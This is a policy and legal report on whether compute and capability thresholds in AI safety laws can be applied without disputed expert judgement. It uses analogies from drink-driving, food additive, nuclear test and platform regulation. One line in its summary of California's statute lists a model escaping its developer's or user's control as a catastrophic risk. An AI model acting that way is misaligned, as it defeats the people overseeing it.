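# Whether compute thresholds and capability-based AI rules can be enforced without contested technical judgement

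## How AI laws decide which models and companies they cover

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each law needs a trigger, a condition that determines which models and companies it covers. Legislators have used two kinds. A compute threshold applies when training a model took more than a fixed amount of computation. A capability threshold applies when a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws with a compute threshold, and each of those laws also depends on capability at some later point. It matters whether regulators and courts can apply these triggers without settling questions on which qualified experts disagree, because a company that wants to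 stay outside a law, or faces a fine under it, has an incentive to raise such questions.

### Training runs and training compute

A model consists largely of weights, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, the developer's computers have the model guess the next word in a passage of text, compare the guess with the actual word, and shift the weights slightly to improve the guess. They repeat this across an enormous body of text, often for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning).

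Training a model consists of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on numbers that computers store in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One such operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Engineers also use FLOPS to mean operations per second, which is a speed, but the legal thresholds are totals. The definition in the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The thresholds now in law are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If a chip manages 10^15 operations a second in practice, ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in a little under four months.

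Legislators used training compute as a sign of capability because, when they were drafting, models trained with more compute and data had generally turned out more capable. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of what a model can do. The Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", which the recital defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that qualifies this year may therefore no longer qualify in two years, even if the model itself has not changed. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the EU's legislators set an initial threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then building.

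Compute can also be estimated much earlier than capability. A developer has to reserve chips, power and money before a large training run starts, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this as the reason a developer can notify the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be well before training ends. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's abilities better once it is on the market. If a law applied only once that knowledge was available, its pre-release precautions would come too late.

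Compute is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for what these laws are meant to address. A compute threshold can cover a mediocre model that was trained wastefully and miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently.

### Evaluations and frameworks

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers might ask it to solve practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory, or have it try to break into a simulated computer network. The score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance through better prompts, extra tools, more attempts or additional training. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did too little elicitation, and it is often hard to tell which.

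A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Several large developers published such documents voluntarily before any law required them. The California statute, of which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial full copy, now obliges the largest developers to write one, publish it and follow it. Among other things the framework has to describe the thresholds by which the company identifies capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines that phrase at some length. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model's part in the incident must be of a listed kind:

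- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of its developer or user.

So California has a capability threshold too, but the legislature left the developer to draw it.

### The four laws

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law kept the number and its wording. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic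 Risk* (2025) recounts that he signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

New York followed with the RAISE Act. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and a substantial rewrite (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third statute, SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the three to make developers hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

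*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets the trigger, and *Article 101* sets the fines (both cited from the European Commission's edition). Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) briefly lists the duties.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; test the model, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
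| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All covered developers: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million: publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours; above $500 million, also a disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
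| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, with yearly disclosure; above $500 million, also a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The AI Act also places lighter duties on providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

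For a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European fine is €600 million, against $1 million per violation in California. The Commission also has powers that the state attorneys general lack under these statutes. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists requests for access to a model, orders to reduce a risk, and the withdrawal of a model from the market. It describes technical dialogue with developers as the AI Office's preferred first step, with the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A developer facing a nine-figure fine or a recall will contest findings that it might accept if the fine were a million dollars, so serious disputes over evidence are more likely under the European rules.

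The compute threshold also has a different legal role in the US state laws and the EU. The three state laws define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model above 10^26, however dangerous it is. In the EU the legal test is capability, and a model above 10^25 is presumed to meet it. The developer may try to rebut that presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set as well as compute.

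In Europe, the developer of a model that used 5 × 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission, and can then argue about the model's capability. California's statute does not cover the same model, and no official can bring it in. The California legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

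The state laws use revenue as a second trigger. A developer above 10^26 operations but below $500 million in revenue must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But the civil-penalty clauses in all three statutes cover only "large" frontier developers, those above the revenue line, so the statutes themselves set no fine for a smaller company that breaches these duties.

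New York reached this arrangement by scaling back an earlier version of its law, which combined the 10^26 figure with a training-cost test of $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the rewrite replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Whatever the political reasons, the revenue test is easier to apply because companies already keep accounts of their revenue. A cost test requires someone to put a price on computation, and a developer that owns its chips has no invoice for it.

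### Writing, applying and revising a trigger

A contested technical judgement here means a finding that a decision-maker must make to apply a rule, and on which qualified experts with the same evidence disagree. Such judgements can enter a compute or capability threshold at three points.

The EU set its compute threshold at 10^25 and the American states set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. Neither figure follows from an agreed theory of how much computation makes a model dangerous, and experts could argue about it indefinitely. But a legislature is entitled to settle the question by voting, much as it does with a speed limit, and an official who later applies the threshold does not have to defend it.

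Someone has to decide whether a particular model is over the line. For a compute threshold, this requires a total and the records behind it. The three state statutes specify which stages count (the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification), but none prescribes a method for counting. The EU's capability test is much more open. Under Article 51, an assessor has to judge high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. Both kinds of rule also need ordinary legal interpretation, which is seldom a technical problem. For instance, the Illinois legislature's online text prints the threshold of 10^26 operations as "1026", which read literally would cover almost any model ever trained, but a judge could correct that without a computer scientist.

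A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computation, so someone has to decide when and how far to move it. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art; the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25 floating-point operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office will include any proposed updates in annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency will do the same from 2029.

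California's instructions for that review nearly amount to a theory of what makes a trigger enforceable. The department must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. The argument for compute thresholds generalises from these criteria. An official can enforce a trigger mechanically if it is an observable number with a fixed counting method and records that an outsider can check.

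On this argument, training compute qualifies. The operations happen on physical machines over a known period, and they leave contracts, logs and electricity bills. The weakest part of the case is the fixed method. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, and finds a need for standardised methodologies. It looks like a regulator could close this gap by choosing a method and publishing it. Experts might think the choice a poor one, but the rule could then operate without their agreement.

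According to the same argument, capability has no natural unit, test results change with the effort testers put in, and evaluation records show only what the model did during the evaluation. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of virology problems. Its developer and a regulator can accept that figure and the testing method, and still disagree in good faith about whether the model would give real help to someone making a weapon.

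## What it means to apply a rule without deciding a disputed technical question

A dispute over what a 40 per cent virology score means matters legally only if the law depends on the answer. If the law depends instead on how many operations a training run used, an official can apply it without settling that dispute. This is the main attraction of a fixed number. Lawmakers have used such limits for decades to regulate drink-driving, food additives, nuclear tests and online platforms. Those limits spared officials a hard question, but they also started new arguments, often about measurement, which were not always easier to resolve.

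### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges what someone did. Either way, somebody may have to find out how dangerous it is to drive at 110 km/h, but lawmakers do this once for a rule, while each court does it again for a standard. So an official can apply a rule without deciding a disputed technical question if someone with authority has already decided it, rightly or wrongly, and the official has no power to reopen it.

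Kaplow treated the choice between rules and standards largely as a matter of cost. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more for courts to apply and for people who want to know in advance what the law requires. Roughly, suppose a rule costs an extra D to write and saves c each time someone has to work out what the law requires. The rule is then cheaper if that happens more than D/c times. A speed limit easily passes this test because millions of drivers consult it. A frontier AI law covers far fewer companies, so the cost argument for a fixed trigger depends on c being large. That seems plausible, since a full dispute over one model's capabilities could occupy expert witnesses for months.

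A rule doesn't have to be simple, and a standard doesn't have to be complicated. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, an article from 1983, showed this with the American rule that retired airline pilots at 60. He imagined a lawmaker who wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. The lawmaker could write any of these:

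- nobody may fly a commercial aeroplane after their sixtieth birthday;
- nobody may fly a commercial aeroplane if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident;
- nobody may fly a commercial aeroplane if they fall into a disqualifying cell of a set of tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other variables.

Diver compared such drafts on three qualities. A draft is transparent if everyone concerned gives its words the same meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match the lawmaker's purpose. The birthday draft is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" draft looks closest to the purpose, but examiners will interpret it differently. The tables may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but they take a lot of work to use.

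A compute threshold is like the birthday, and a capability threshold is like "unreasonable risk". A legislature could also write a rule like the tables, with a fixed set of tests and a pass mark for each.

Diver also considered softening the age limit with an exception for especially fit pilots, and found the same problem. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for people who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. The EU's AI Act also combines a numerical limit with an exception, since a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations may argue that the model is an exception.

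Any rule covers some cases its purpose does not and misses others it should cover. If pilots must retire at 60, a healthy 61-year-old has to stop flying, while a 58-year-old with an undetected heart condition can continue. An official who made an exception whenever the rule fit a case poorly would be judging each pilot's risk again, and the rule would work like a case-by-case standard. So anyone who wants the benefits of a rule has to accept some results that look wrong in individual cases.

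The Federal Aviation Administration adopted an age limit for pilots in 1959, reasoning that doctors could not reliably predict which pilots would have a heart attack or stroke in the air. A federal appeals court upheld the limit in 1960, and the agency kept refusing pilots' requests for exemptions until Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007. Medical experts disagreed about ageing pilots throughout. The agency's rule-makers and Congress faced that disagreement, but inspectors did not have to resolve it to decide whether a particular captain could fly.

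### What counts as a contested technical judgement

A contested technical judgement is always a finding about how the world works, though several other kinds of disagreement look similar at first.

Suppose a law closes a bridge to lorries over 40 tonnes. One scale shows a lorry at 39.8 tonnes and another shows it at 40.3. The difference is measurement error. Engineers agree on what they are measuring and roughly how far off a scale can be, so more weighings or a stated margin will deal with it.

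Suppose the engineers agree that the yearly chance of collapse is one in 1,000,000 under a 40-tonne limit and one in 100,000 under a 44-tonne limit. If they still disagree about which limit to adopt, they disagree about how much risk to accept for more trade. Engineers have no special authority over that value choice. If a haulier claims that "lorry" does not include the trailer, the dispute is about what a word means, and a judge can settle it by reading the statute.

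If the law instead closed the bridge to any vehicle that "would endanger its structure", applying it would require a contested technical judgement. Two engineers could study the same inspection records, use different models of how steel fatigues, and reach opposite conclusions about the same lorry. Weighing the lorry again, taking a vote or looking up the law's words in a dictionary wouldn't settle the disagreement, so an official who had to decide would be choosing between experts.

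One dispute often contains several of these kinds of question. In the virology example, the 40 per cent score has a margin of error. Whether "real help" means help beyond what a search engine offers is a question of definition, and how much extra risk a society should tolerate is a value choice. Whether a model with that score would get a novice past the hard steps of making a weapon is a contested technical judgement. The parties also have reasons to present one kind of question as another. A company that thinks a limit too strict will do better by disputing the science than by saying that it would accept more risk.

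Diver described an experiment that could help to tell the cases apart. A researcher would give the same set of hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must use a rule, and record how often they agree with one another, how often they give the answers the rule-maker wanted, and how long they take. Agreement among the respondents measures the rule's transparency. A regulator could run a version of this by giving one set of test records to ten qualified assessors separately. If they split on whether the model crosses the line, the finding is contested in the sense used here. Diver thought such measures were at best expensive proxies, and a high rate of agreement would not show that the assessors were right.

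If the bridge statute required officials to use a particular fatigue model, they would reach a definite answer about the lorry whatever engineers thought about steel. Much of the rest of this report depends on whether lawmakers specified a method in this way.

### Blood alcohol and the breath-testing machine

A prosecutor who has to prove that a driver was impaired relies on evidence such as slurred speech, a stagger or a missed turn, and a defence lawyer can offer another explanation for each. Where the law sets a blood-alcohol limit, such as New Jersey's 0.08 per cent, a driver over the limit is guilty "per se", and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the alcohol affected the driving.

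In the early 2000s, New Jersey's police began replacing their ageing breathalysers with a new device, the Alcotest. Twenty defendants in one county challenged it, and the New Jersey Supreme Court decided the case in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The court appointed a retired judge as special master to examine the machine, and he heard four months of testimony. After the manufacturer joined the case, the court sent the matter back to him so that the defendants' experts could examine the source code. The court suspended drunk-driving prosecutions, appeals and sentencing from January 2006 until March 2008. More than 10,000 cases were put on hold, according to Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court to Weigh Alcohol Test Reliability* (2013).

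Much of the argument concerned how the machine converts breath alcohol to blood alcohol. The statute sets its limit in terms of blood, so the machine assumes that a given volume of blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The true ratio varies from person to person. The court kept the figure because the evidence showed that it underestimates blood alcohol in the vast majority of people, though it accepted that the figure may disadvantage a small number. Other legislatures have avoided the question by writing the ratio into the offence. California's drink-driving law counts grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood or per 210 litres of breath, a ratio of 2,100. California's Supreme Court held in 1994 that a driver facing the per se charge could not argue that his own ratio was different.

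One of the remaining challenges concerned ordinary measurement error. Drivers give at least two breath samples, and the readings must agree within a tolerance, which the machine's software had set at twice the proper value. The court ordered the proper tolerance restored (0.01 percentage points, or 5 per cent either side of the mean) and excluded results in pending cases that did not meet it.

The minimum breath volume raised questions of both physiology and fairness. The court lowered it from 1.5 litres to 1.2 only for women over 60, because the record showed that only they might be physically unable to blow more. It found that this did not violate equal protection.

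The source code contained a bug. When a driver gave a third sample, the program could write past the end of the memory set aside for it (a buffer overflow) and report a wrong final figure. The machine still printed the correct readings for each sample, so the court could order the state to recalculate every affected result with a corrective formula.

The closest thing to a contested technical judgement was the defendants' claim that the whole program was too badly written to trust, since it followed no recognised design standard. The court declined to impose any programming standard. It noted that an exhaustive review had found few actual errors, and it described the remaining complaints as stylistic or theoretical. In effect, it asked whether anyone had shown a wrong result, which is a narrower question than whether the software was good.

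Litigation continued after the 2008 ruling. *State v. Holland* (2011), in the New Jersey Appellate Division, concerned whether results counted if technicians had calibrated the machine with a different make of digital thermometer from the one the ruling named. In 2013, lawyers for 20 defendants claimed that the state had failed to make the software changes and build the database of results that the court had ordered, and they lost (Insurance Journal, *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest*, 2013). In 2018, after the authorities charged a police sergeant with skipping a thermometer check during calibration, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that results from machines calibrated without that check were inadmissible, which put more than 20,000 tests in doubt.

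Although the 0.08 per cent limit was meant to simplify matters and still led to a lot of litigation, no later case reopened the question of whether a driver at that level is really impaired. The disputes also narrowed over time, from the reliability of the whole device to one thermometer. They were common to all drivers, so one set of hearings on the Alcotest could serve more than 10,000 of them, whereas impairment is a different question for each defendant.

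### Additives that cause cancer

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960. Both clauses work as a limit of zero, though neither contains a number. They removed the need to judge what dose of a carcinogen is safe, which toxicologists could not then do with any confidence. The health secretary at the time told Congress that his scientists would have full discretion to decide whether a substance had caused cancer in test animals, but no discretion after that.

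This worked as long as the chemists' instruments were crude. In the 1950s they could typically find a contaminant at parts per million, and by the 1980s at parts per billion or less. The ban now covered substances that nobody would have detected in 1958, so it had become far stricter in practice even though the law had not changed. Toxicologists had meanwhile developed ways to estimate the risk from a small dose, and some of the estimated risks were tiny.

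The Food and Drug Administration tried to use those estimates when it approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though both had caused cancer in animals. It put the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for the first and one in nine million for the second. In Public Citizen v. Young (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled against the agency because Congress had left no exception for trivial risks. The Environmental Protection Agency made a similar argument for residues of four pesticides in processed food, and the appeals court in San Francisco rejected it in Les v. Reilly (1992). The judges said that if the clause had become outdated, Congress would have to change it.

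Neither court had to decide a contested technical question. The agencies had found that the substances caused cancer in animals, and legally that was all that mattered. The disagreement was over whether a risk of one in 19 billion justified banning a dye, a value choice that Congress had already made. The clause was easy to enforce, but by the 1980s it served its purpose poorly. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, pointed out in 1987 that the law could keep out a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while an older, more dangerous one stayed on the market.

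Congress has retreated from the clause twice. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban saccharin after rats on very high doses developed bladder tumours. Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, and within months Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, replacing a rule with a standard. The Environmental Protection Agency now has to judge whether there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which brings back the questions about dose and exposure that the clause had removed.

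The clause still applies mechanically to food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The agency noted that the mechanism involved does not occur in humans, but the clause did not require it to find that the dye was dangerous to people.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

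The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a numerical limit but left a real scientific dispute unresolved. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974 and agreed not to test any nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The limit meant they did not have to judge which tests served to develop large new warheads. It also let them reach an agreement without a complete ban, which had failed partly over whether one side could detect the other's small explosions.

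Nobody disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but each side had to estimate the other's yields from a distance, mainly from seismic waves. Seismologists used the relation m = a + b × log₁₀(Y), where m is the magnitude recorded at distant stations, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. American scientists knew the yields of many tests at their own site in Nevada. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same yield produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. The constant a therefore had to be higher for Soviet tests, and experts disagreed about how much.

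Because the scale is logarithmic, a small disagreement about a becomes a large one about Y. Suppose b is 0.75 and the uncorrected Nevada formula gives a Soviet test a yield of 400 kilotons. Correcting a by 0.2 lowers the estimate to about 216 kilotons, which violates the limit, while correcting it by 0.35 lowers the estimate to about 137 kilotons, which is legal. These numbers are only illustrative, but two seismologists with identical recordings could disagree about whether a test broke the limit.

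From 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists outside government disagreed. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technical advisers, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. Supporters of a complete test ban suspected the administration of using the uncertainty to put off further limits. Whether or not they were right, the uncertainty allowed a government to dispute compliance if it wanted to.

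The treaty's drafters had foreseen some of this, and a 1974 protocol required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of past explosions so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was to happen on ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

The two governments ended the argument by changing what they measured. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The American team used a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock and from that the yield. A new protocol, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to make such on-site measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to use seismic stations inside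 the other's territory.

This is weaker evidence for the new method than it seems. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the protocol came into force, and the United States held its last in September 1992, so the method was never tried against a serious accusation.

### Counting 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The European Commission applies this threshold instead of judging whether each platform can spread illegal or harmful material widely enough to threaten society. In April 2023 it applied the threshold to Zalando, a Berlin fashion retailer, which challenged the decision in court.

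Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site. Only the second activity made it an "online platform" under the Act, so only people who had seen the outside sellers' material counted towards the threshold. The site had about 83.3 million monthly users, well above the threshold. Zalando could not easily tell which of them had seen that material, so it multiplied the total by the outside sellers' share of sales, 37 per cent, and arrived at about 30.8 million, well below the threshold (Pinsent Masons, 2025).

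The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled for the Commission in September 2025. An active recipient need only be exposed to the sellers' information, for instance by seeing a product's name or photograph. A share of sales measures buying, so it was the wrong figure to multiply by. Because Zalando could not separate the users who had been exposed from those who had not, the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). For some products, the site had shown a single page for Zalando and the outside sellers, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

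The court needed no expert to decide the case. It interpreted a phrase and then made Zalando bear the consequences of a missing record, and nobody ever established how many people had looked at an outside seller's product. Zalando had also argued that its carefully checked catalogue posed no systemic risk. The court held, without assessing that catalogue, that counting users was not a manifestly inappropriate test, because a marketplace of that size could expose a large part of the population to dangerous products.

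The case also tested whether a law can fix a number of users without fixing a method for counting them. The Act allows the Commission to set a method by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament and the member states can object, but the Commission had not done so. Zalando complained that companies were therefore all counting differently. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the court replied that the law was still certain enough, because each provider had to choose a reliable method that did not underestimate its number of users. The firm observed that the ruling may have reduced the pressure on the Commission to write a common method.

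A week later, in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court limited how the Commission could set a method for counting users. The Commission charges large platforms a yearly fee in proportion to their users. It doubted that the companies' own counts were comparable, so it estimated every platform's users with one method and data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. The court found a common method lawful, partly because the fee depends on each platform's size relative to the others, which makes consistency more important than the exact figure. But the Commission had attached the method to its individual fee decisions, and so avoided the scrutiny that a delegated act would have received. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court annulled the decisions against TikTok and Meta for this reason but kept their effects in place temporarily.

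Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). Its six grounds include claims that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). If the Court of Justice accepts those grounds, the question that the General Court avoided will return, and the Commission may have to show how many users saw the sellers' products.

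### When a number ended the dispute

A fixed number removes the dispute over the question it replaces. Officials stopped arguing about impairment, safe doses of carcinogens and the purpose of a nuclear test, but they usually had to answer a question about measurement instead. That question was easier only under certain conditions.

Rules were much easier to apply when the new question was the same in every case and somebody could answer it for everyone. New Jersey's supreme court could rule on the Alcotest once. The seismic correction for Kazakhstan was also a single question that affected every large Soviet test, but no court or agency had authority over both the US and Soviet governments, and each relied on its own experts for 16 years.

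For drink-driving limits, the law had to fix the method of measurement as well as the number, down to the conversion factors. California drivers cannot dispute the blood-breath ratio, but New Jersey drivers could until a supreme court ruling stopped them. Fixing a method means choosing among approaches that experts may dispute, so whoever chooses needs proper legal authority. The Commission learned this in the TikTok case, and the same would presumably apply to an agency that published a method for counting training compute.

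Records mattered more than precision. The Alcotest's software miscalculated some results, but the raw readings were on the printout, so anyone could redo the calculation. Zalando had no record of who had seen what, so the count rested on a presumption that is now under appeal. The side that has to keep the records also needs a reason to keep good ones, and the General Court's approach provides one, because a company that cannot tell which users saw what has to count them all.

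A margin that favours the accused made some expert disagreements harmless. The ratio New Jersey uses to convert breath alcohol to blood alcohol tends to underestimate, and the machine drops extra decimal places instead of rounding up. The court relied on both when it refused to require a breath-temperature sensor, because they would offset any small overestimate from warm breath. The margin also lets some drivers over the limit escape.

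A threshold is also easier to apply to cases far from it, though drafters only partly control how far away cases fall. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the court noted that Amazon had itself published a figure above the 45 million threshold and was challenging the legality of the rule, so the company never had to argue about how to count. An estimate of training compute that could be wrong by a factor of two matters for a model close to 10^26 operations, but not for one at 10^27. A compute threshold will be hardest to apply if many developers train models just below it, which the threshold gives them some reason to do.

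A number also has to fit its purpose well enough for lawmakers to keep it. The Delaney Clause stayed clear to apply, but Congress dropped it for pesticides because it no longer liked the results. The pilots' age limit was a crude fit as well, yet it lasted almost half a century. One difference may be that the age limit cut short the careers of a few thousand pilots, whereas the saccharin ban would have affected millions of people who used saccharin every day.

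## The doctrine of judicially manageable standards

A judge has to apply a numerical limit even when they think it fits its purpose badly. Most capability thresholds contain no number, so a developer facing a penalty for crossing one could argue that the judge has no standard to apply. A US legal doctrine seems to support this argument. It requires federal courts to decline to decide a claim, however serious the wrong, if no workable legal standard exists for deciding it. If the doctrine covered capability thresholds, the court would dismiss the case before weighing any expert evidence.

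### Voting districts, soldiers and a passport

In the early 1960s Tennessee was still electing its legislature from districts that relied on a 60-year-old census, so votes in areas that had grown counted for less than votes elsewhere. Some voters sued, and a federal trial court dismissed the case. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the US Supreme Court revived it, and listed the signs of a "political question" that courts must leave to the other branches of government:

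- the Constitution assigns the issue to another branch;
- there is "a lack of judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it;
- a court could not decide it without first making a policy choice that does not belong to judges;
- a court could not decide it without showing disrespect to another branch;
- there is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made;
- different branches could cause embarrassment by giving different answers.

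The Court didn't explain what made a standard manageable, but it held that judges could decide the Tennessee claim. It soon gave them a simple test by ruling that districts must contain roughly equal numbers of people.

Eleven years later the Supreme Court did use the doctrine to dismiss a case, *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), as Fallon recounted in *Judicially Manageable Standards and Constitutional Meaning* (2006). Soldiers of the Ohio National Guard had shot dead four students at Kent State University, and the plaintiffs asked a federal court to order changes in how the Guard was organised and supervised. The chief justice stressed that judges lacked the competence to design such a remedy. Yet the Court found no such problem with a claim for damages over the same shootings, where judges had to decide whether soldiers had wronged particular people rather than how to run a militia.

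Gerrymandering, the drawing of district lines to favour one party, was harder for courts to judge than unequal population. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), Democratic voters challenged Pennsylvania's congressional map. All nine justices assumed that a map could be partisan enough to violate the Constitution, but five voted against the challengers. Four of those five, led by Justice Antonin Scalia, said courts had no manageable way to tell when a map had gone too far. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that nobody had found one yet, but thought someone might. The four dissenters proposed three different tests, and Scalia took their disagreement as further evidence that the Constitution did not supply a standard.

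In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), Congress had written the standard itself. A federal statute let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to do this for a boy named Menachem Zivotofsky because US policy was to take no position on who had sovereignty over the city, and the lower courts dismissed his suit as a political question. The Supreme Court disagreed. Judges had to decide whether the statute gave the boy a right and whether Congress had the power to pass it, which are ordinary legal questions that they could answer without deciding the status of Jerusalem. He lost on the merits in 2015, when the Court ruled that the statute intruded on the president's power to recognise foreign states.

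### How much is too much

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) settled the question that Kennedy had left open. The case combined disputes from North Carolina and Maryland. In North Carolina, Republican legislators told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats out of 13, and one of them explained that he did not believe 11 was possible. In Maryland, Democrats needed to move about 10,000 people out of one district to equalise populations. They moved roughly 360,000 out and 350,000 in, and the seat went from Republican to Democratic.

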